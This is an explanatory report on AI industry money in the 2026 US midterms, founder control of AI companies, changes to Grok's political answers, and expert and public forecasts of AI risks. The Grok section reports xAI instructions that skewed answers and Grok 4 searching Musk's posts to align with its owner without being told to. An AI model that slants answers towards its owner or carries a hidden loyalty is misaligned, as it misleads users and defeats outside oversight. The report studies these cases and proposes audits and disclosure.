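Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025. It advocates a single national set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws, and it supports Democrats through one committee (Think Big) and Republicans through another (American Mission). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. These four people gave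 over nine-tenths of the $80.8 million that the network's committees reported raising. The network had announced commitments of $140 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but donors can withdraw pledges, and filings include only money already received.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It favours stricter safeguards and generally defends state laws. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei and about $2.2 million from five Anthropic employees. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, but Anthropic (2026) says the money cannot be used to influence any candidate's election.

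Both sides have a financial interest in the rules. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and critics say the policies Anthropic supports would benefit its business.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for this spending range from about $50 million to well over $100 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
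| Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* | $50.7 million | The two networks, in primaries only |
| UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC | $78.5 million | AI groups on both sides, primaries and general election, filings up to 20 October |
| Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, citing White's tracker | $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races |
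| NDTV Profit | At least $117 million | The two networks, partly by Public First's own figures |

Sledge, who analysed the filings for The Intercept, counted only what the two networks spent on primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. CNBC's figure for primaries was $7.4 million higher, at $58.1 million, because it included other groups that want stronger safeguards. Two such groups spent $5.8 million on one race in New York, which would explain most of the difference. The parts of CNBC's total that UA.News lists add up to only $73.0 million, leaving $5.5 million unexplained.

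Public First says it spent more than $63 million, which is the highest total and the hardest to check. That figure may include advertisements that promote a policy without asking anyone to vote for a candidate. Counts of congressional races leave out state contests, such as the election for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million.

### A primary in Manhattan

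The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Think Big spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a Leading the Future donor.

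Groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting Alex Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Over $13 million came from Public First's Democratic committee. Cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded another group that spent $3.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

The side that spent more than twice as much lost, but this doesn't show that its money was wasted. Lasher was the favourite from the start. The district's long-serving congressman and the state's governor endorsed him, and the billionaire Michael Bloomberg provided at least $10 million, more than Think Big spent against Bores. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% by the day before the vote. The attacks had brought him national press coverage, which may have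 helped him. His supporters' money may have helped too, and one race isn't enough to separate the two effects.

Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company. The companies may have gained more before the campaign than from the election itself, because the governor had persuaded lawmakers to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported the final version of the law while opposing Bores, who had wanted a stronger one.

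Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed, partly to warn others. The network copied this method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat.

### The November losses

After the primaries, the two networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 supporting Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked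 committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. This difference doesn't show that Leading the Future's money changed any results, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who were likely to win anyway.

Voters had other reasons to reject Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and in 2026 people were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than both AI networks combined. About $205 million of it went to Texas, where his Senate candidate lost.

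### Money against public opinion

Sherrod Brown lost in 2024 but won in 2026, even though Fairshake spent $64 million against him the second time, about 50% more than the first. The state and the spender were the same, so the national mood probably made much of the difference. This result fits Kunievsky's assumption that persuasion costs more as opinion becomes more lopsided, though two elections are weak evidence for it.

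Political spending can still succeed when it defends existing policy. In California, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and other opponents of a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth raised more than $375 million and outspent the tax's supporters 250 to 1. On election night, the measure appeared to be heading for defeat.

Money may also matter more when few voters are paying attention. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Al Olszewski lost a Montana primary by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. Olszewski blames the money, but with a margin that large he might have lost anyway. The advertisements rarely mentioned AI. Leading the Future deliberately had them discuss subjects such as jobs and immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*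 (2026), so voters could not easily punish a candidate for the source of the money. But in the Illinois primaries in March, the industry's involvement became an issue in itself, and the Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) describes the results as mixed.

Donors ultimately want legislation, and winning an election doesn't guarantee it. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future's network backed in Florida, later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. But stopping a law is easier than passing one, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and a minority can block them. Before the election, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit, predicted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that the spending would pay off in the new Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former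 adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit. Neither prediction has been tested, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.

### What non-disclosing groups hide

Public First Action does not have to name its donors because it is a social welfare organisation under US tax law. Campaigning for or against candidates may not be its main activity, which is usually taken to mean that campaigning must account for less than half its spending. A super PAC must name its donors, but if the non-profit gives it money, the filing names only the non-profit. At least $5.5 million from anonymous donors reached Public First's super PACs this way, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Brad Carson, who heads the organisation, told CNBC that its donors included employees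 of OpenAI and Google.

News organisations widely assumed that Anthropic's first $20 million donation to Public First would pay for election advertising. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company did not reveal that the money couldn't be used to influence elections until a journalist asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, politicians may have thought that Public First had more money for campaigns than it did.

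The restriction also matters less than it seems. If Public First Action spends $40 million of Anthropic's money on public education, the usual reading of the tax rule lets it spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections. Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. One of the group's advertisements said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him about AI safeguards.

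Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, but its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation, does not disclose its donors. Because there is secret funding on both sides, voters cannot tell whether a campaign about AI safety or innovation is funded by a concerned citizen or a competitor.

### Who can overrule an owner

Election spending is public enough for opponents to respond to it, but a person who controls an AI company can act without telling anyone. The company's voting rules determine who could stop them.

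Ordinary shares carry one vote each, so a founder who sells most of the company loses control of it. Many technology companies therefore give founders special shares, often with ten votes each. A founder with a tenth of the shares would then have a majority, with 100 votes for every 90 held by other shareholders. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta while owning about 13% of the company.

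Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, protects its founders' control even more firmly. Fortune reported that month that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The founders' special share lets them give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, without losing their vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

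This arrangement could protect costly safety decisions from investors who want quick profits. The trust's majority on the board also gives outsiders some power over the founders, and seven people are less likely to agree on an abuse of power than one person is to commit it. But public shareholders can do almost nothing if the founders and the trust both make a bad decision, and an amendment can change the trust's power.

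A board with formal control of a company cannot always enforce its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned to the job within five days.

### Changes to Grok's answers

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's political answers. Besides training the model, xAI writes standing instructions that Grok receives with every question. Anyone who can edit them can change millions of answers within minutes. Users noticed several such changes in 2025 on X, where Grok replies to posts in public.

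| Date | Instruction | What users saw | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Grok left out such sources when asked who spread the most misinformation | An employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without approval |
| May | Give a particular answer on a political topic | Grok mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" that broke company policy |
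| July | Match the tone of users' posts and do not fear offending people | Grok praised Hitler | Old instructions were active for 16 hours by mistake and made Grok copy extremist posts |

These explanations may be true, but each describes a mistake or a rogue employee, and outsiders could not check them. They also show how few people needed to be involved, since by xAI's account, a change made by one person reached the public without the company's approval in February and again in May.

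There is better evidence that Musk himself influenced other changes to Grok. In June 2025, Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In July, he apologised for Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok was naming low birth rates, a concern Musk often raises. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half the answers to the right, although some answers on social issues had moved left.

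The X feed experiment could not show whether the owner intended the effect. In Grok's case, Musk announced his wishes before the answers changed, but nobody has measured whether the new answers changed users' opinions. Grok is also an unusually open case, because it answers in public and Musk comments on it publicly. It would be much harder to detect a company slightly changing a private assistant through training rather than written instructions, and harder still to detect a secret loyalty.

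Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align itself with the company, and xAI added an instruction telling it to reach its own conclusions. If this account is right, a model can come to favour its owner without being instructed to.

### Employees who object

Brockman planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million in 2026. He cancelled the gift after the New York primary because so many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. The employees had no formal say over how he spent his own money, but he needed them, and a competitor would gladly have hired them.

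Employees have also changed company policy. In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google did not renew the contract. Staff have limited power, though. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

An owner with AI workers would have less reason to listen to staff objections, but there is little public evidence that any wealthy individual has replaced staff with AI to silence dissent. Musk cut Twitter's workforce from almost 8,000 to about 1,500 in the months after he bought it in 2022. This shows that an owner can remove most of a platform's staff and keep it running, but the cuts came before AI could do much of the employees' work, so they are weak evidence about AI's effects.

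The nearest example may be Meta's review of new features. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of whether a change might harm users' privacy or safety. Previously, human reviewers had to approve changes before release. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for complex ones. Its motive appears to have been speed, and nothing NPR reported suggests that Zuckerberg wanted to avoid dissent. But human reviewers can refuse to approve a change or tell a journalist about it, and automating their work removes that check whatever the motive.

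The evidence would be thin even if the practice were common, because companies usually attribute layoffs to costs, and the private offices that manage rich families' affairs publish almost nothing. Most AI systems in 2026 need people to direct and check them, so an owner still needs some skilled staff.

### What AI adds to the influence of wealth

Rich people funded candidates and bought newspapers long before AI. AI's main effect on the midterms was to create new fortunes and a new reason to spend them on politics. The filings do not show that the networks used AI to persuade voters more effectively, and their advertisements were ordinary. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave far more to politics in general than to their AI network. Their general giving came to $116 million, mostly for Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

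A chatbot can give its owner more direct and less visible political influence than a newspaper can. A newspaper owner needs editors and reporters to carry out a political line, and critics can see the slant because every reader gets the same paper. A chatbot's owner can change the line with one instruction, and each user gets a different answer in private, often to a question they would once have researched from several sources. Users can switch to a competing chatbot in seconds, and Grok's most obvious changes caused a scandal within days, but competition protects users much less against subtle changes, which they may not notice.

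Singular loyalty could matter more than either, but that is still mostly an argument about the future.

### Disclosure and audits

The US Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* prevents Congress from limiting independent election spending, but it upheld disclosure rules. The DISCLOSE Act would require non-profits that spend money on elections to name their large donors. Senate Republicans have blocked versions of it several times since 2010. Such a law would have exposed the donors behind Public First's $5.5 million. It would not have changed the New York race much, because voters already knew that backers of AI companies were paying for the advertisements.

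Investors can also demand that founders' extra voting rights expire. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US pension funds, recommends a limit of seven years. This would return power to other shareholders, who may care more about profit than about political neutrality.

The simplest remedy for chatbots is to publish their standing instructions, as xAI began to do after the South Africa incident. Outsiders can then see each change, if the published version matches the one in use. Publication does not reveal what the company did in training, so auditors also have to test the answers. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models matching requests from the left and the right, such as essays for and against the same policy, and graded whether they helped both sides equally. Grok 4 scored 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Grok could evidently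 help both sides equally well even though its own opinions had moved towards Musk's. A useful audit would therefore also have to ask chatbots directly for their opinions, and repeat the questions after every update.

An AI company's test of its competitors cannot replace an independent test. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an outside audit each year and to give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Similar rules for chatbots would also need safeguards against abuse by auditors. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", which gives officials a say in what counts as neutral. An independent auditor could publish its questions and the chatbots' answers so that anyone could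 check its conclusions.

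## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Filings and police records cover only past events, so researchers have to ask people to judge the chance of something new, such as a national blackout caused by hackers using AI agents. The answers depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and each expert may answer again. This lets the experts correct misunderstandings and learn from one another without deferring to the most famous person on the panel.

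*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 people from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. Every participant had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, and 79% were from Europe or North America.

The panel considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, such as a total surveillance state. The organisers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighted by the points, so the score combines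 likelihood with severity. For example, an expert who gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would have a score of 3.15 and put the chance of catastrophe at 15%.

| Risk | Rank by severity score | Experts who named it among their three main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Joint first (3.49) | 26.8% (first) |
| Concentration of power | Fourth (3.47) | 23.5% (second) |
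| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Outside the top five | 22.1% (third) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |

The order of the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and 18% for concentration of power, each with a margin of about six points. It expected these figures to fall to 12% and 11% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The panel's main concerns were also spread across many risks. If members had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and the most popular received only about twice that.

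Experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is. They disagreed more about concentration of power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. They agreed much more about who is exposed (mainly users and the public) and who should act (mainly the developers of general-purpose models, governments and regulators).

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be little more than 20%. The organisers did not ask for a combined figure and warn against inferring one.

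They also acknowledge that the panel may be unusually worried, since only 20% of the 826 experts they invited took part, while others put themselves forward. The categories also make it harder to compare governments, wealthy individuals and malicious users, because they group risks by type of harm rather than by user. "Cyberattacks and weapons" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal's attacks, and another category combines a ministry's surveillance with a troll farm's propaganda.

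### Probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute

Forecasters usually give the probability of a precisely defined event, so that others can check the forecast later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer such questions every month. The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, also included members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

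One question asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by then. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21%, to a much larger disaster from cyberattacks and weapons alone. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, since the Delphi panel also counted damage to rights and democracy, but the two groups still clearly disagree about the near future.

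Forecasters imagining future events most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, and many of the events they imagined did not involve misuse.

The median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two (China and Russia) until 2040, but gave a chance of about 25% that there would be at least four if AI progress were rapid. This is one of the few published probabilities that bear on how governments might use AI, although a country can become authoritarian for many other reasons.

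The forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI are easier to compare with the past. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to about $21 billion in 2025. The last row of the table shows what losses would be if they kept growing at that rate.

| Scenario | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
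| Growth continues as in 2022–2025 | $26 billion | $42 billion | $86 billion |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expected less internet crime in 2031 than the recent trend implies. The forecast covers all internet crime, whether or not it involves AI. It is not alarmist, though experts may have good reason to expect growth to slow.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a test of solving virology problems. Over ten years, those yearly risks add up to about 3% and 14%.

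The experts also considered a scenario in which AI lets many non-experts make influenza. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they predicted that the risk would fall back close to its starting level if frontier models were both kept closed and well protected against misuse, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Restricting models this way is already harder because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

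### Forecasts that events have tested

*Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it did not happen.

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people estimated the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. Their final forecast was 4%, and the organisers ruled that no qualifying attack had occurred. The threshold was fairly low, since a two-hour outage could count, but the rules excluded pure espionage, such as the operations by GTG-1002 and the suspected Russian group.

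These two results are weak evidence of skill. Even if the true chance of the second attack had been 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance that it would not happen. To test a forecaster who says 4%, researchers need dozens of similar questions. If the forecasts are accurate, the answer to about one in 25 should be yes.

The best broader test is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the results give no reason to dismiss either group. However, people who forecast well three years ahead may not forecast well to 2050.

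Forecasters have also misjudged how fast AI improves. Their predictions for 2025 were too low on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and too high on a programming test, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that some ignored the existing trend in hacking scores and others expected companies to avoid publishing alarming results. Forecasts that depend on a level of AI ability can also go out of date when forecasters misjudge AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its biology experts were underestimating existing models.

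Small details in a forecasting question's wording also matter. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

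Some of the panel's figures also depend on whether AI progress is slow or rapid, and it is unclear how likely the panel considers each case. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, pointed out that the institute had asked members to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, then reported that share as a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario may not think that scenario is 30% likely.

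### What share prices measure

Some economists take market prices more seriously than other forecasts because investors lose money when they are wrong. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether US share prices reflect news about AI risks.

 AI risks came up in only 0.31% of *Wall Street Journal* articles in 2016, compared with 7.70% in 2025.

Shen used software to sort 7,787 of these articles by topic and built daily measures of news about four kinds of risk, including malicious use and misinformation. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved when there was more news of each kind than expected. If investors regard a risk as serious and hard to avoid, shares more exposed to it should earn a different average return.

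Only the misinformation measure showed this reliably. Shares that rose most when it rose earned about 0.5% a month more than those that rose least, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. But the measure peaked mainly on news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and US executive orders. Shen interprets the extra return as compensation for uncertainty about regulation, so it is weak evidence of how much harm investors expect from false information.

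The malicious-use measure had no reliable link to returns, but investors may still think misuse is harmful. Fraud against one company barely affects an investor who owns shares in hundreds, and share prices do not reflect harm to a dissident or a deceived pensioner. The data also end in December 2025, before most of the hacking cases that AI companies reported in 2026.

### Worry about AI and worry about its users

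Polls usually ask about AI in general. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Across the 25 countries in Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 34% were mainly concerned and a median of 16% were mainly excited.

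People trust some governments more than others to regulate AI. In the same 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from trusting it not to misuse AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans in August 2025, 48% said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, and 24% said it should be allowed to. In the same poll, 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos. None of these questions were about wealthy individuals.

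Public concern about a harm is not a prediction that it will happen. Before the 2024 US election, 57% of Americans told Pew that they were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread false information about the candidates, but the predicted surge of AI disinformation did not come. People can easily say they are very concerned when a question names a harm. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a probability instead, the public gave a far lower one than experts did. The polls also predate the hacking cases and the Pentagon dispute of 2026, so opinions may have changed.

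### Human misuse or autonomous AI

*Why They Disagree* examines the reasons people give for their opinions. It used AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, mostly with scientists and technology executives, then labelled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation.

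| Topic | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to humanity's survival | 87 | 106 | 16 |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 11 | 89 | 14 |
| Mass surveillance and privacy | 16 | 26 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Democracy and political accountability | 3 | 23 | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 4 | 11 | 1 |

Guests were fairly evenly divided over humanity's survival but mostly pessimistic about misuse. Some cited misuse to argue against the older fear of AI itself. The eight speakers who said that AI has no will of its own count as optimists about survival because they thought people would stay in control of the machines, even though they expected those people to do harm. Three others saw misuse as a threat to survival, arguing that AI makes destructive tools cheaper and easier to use, so a few people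 who want to cause mass death could succeed.

In a comparison of opposing arguments about survival made by guests on one podcast, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect and 26% concerned predictions, while only 19% concerned present facts and 11% values. More evidence about how AI agents behave could therefore change some minds. But the guests are not a sample of experts, and the counts measure how often they made an argument, not how good it was.

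### Expert rankings and recorded harm

Fraud did not make the Delphi panel's top five on either list, but it is one of the harms that people report most often. It has overtaken ransomware as a concern for business leaders, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cyber risk in 2026* (Moschetta and Winslow, 2026). The panel put cyberattacks and weapons first. AI-assisted hacking is common, but there is no public record of an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people, and laboratory trials have not shown that AI helps novices much with biological weapons.

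The panel's rankings can differ from the record of past harm without being wrong, because the panel scored the worst outcomes as well as the usual ones. For example, a 1% chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 10,000 certain deaths. The AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025 were less than 1% of the panel's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe.

Harms are also more likely to be recorded when they have an identifiable victim who can complain. A person who loses savings to a cloned voice may call the police, but nobody files a report when a platform's owner changes its feed or a government gains the ability to watch everyone. Concentration of power would therefore rank low in any count of incidents even if the experts were right about it. Experts also have few records to check their views against, which helps explain why they disagreed so much about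 this risk.
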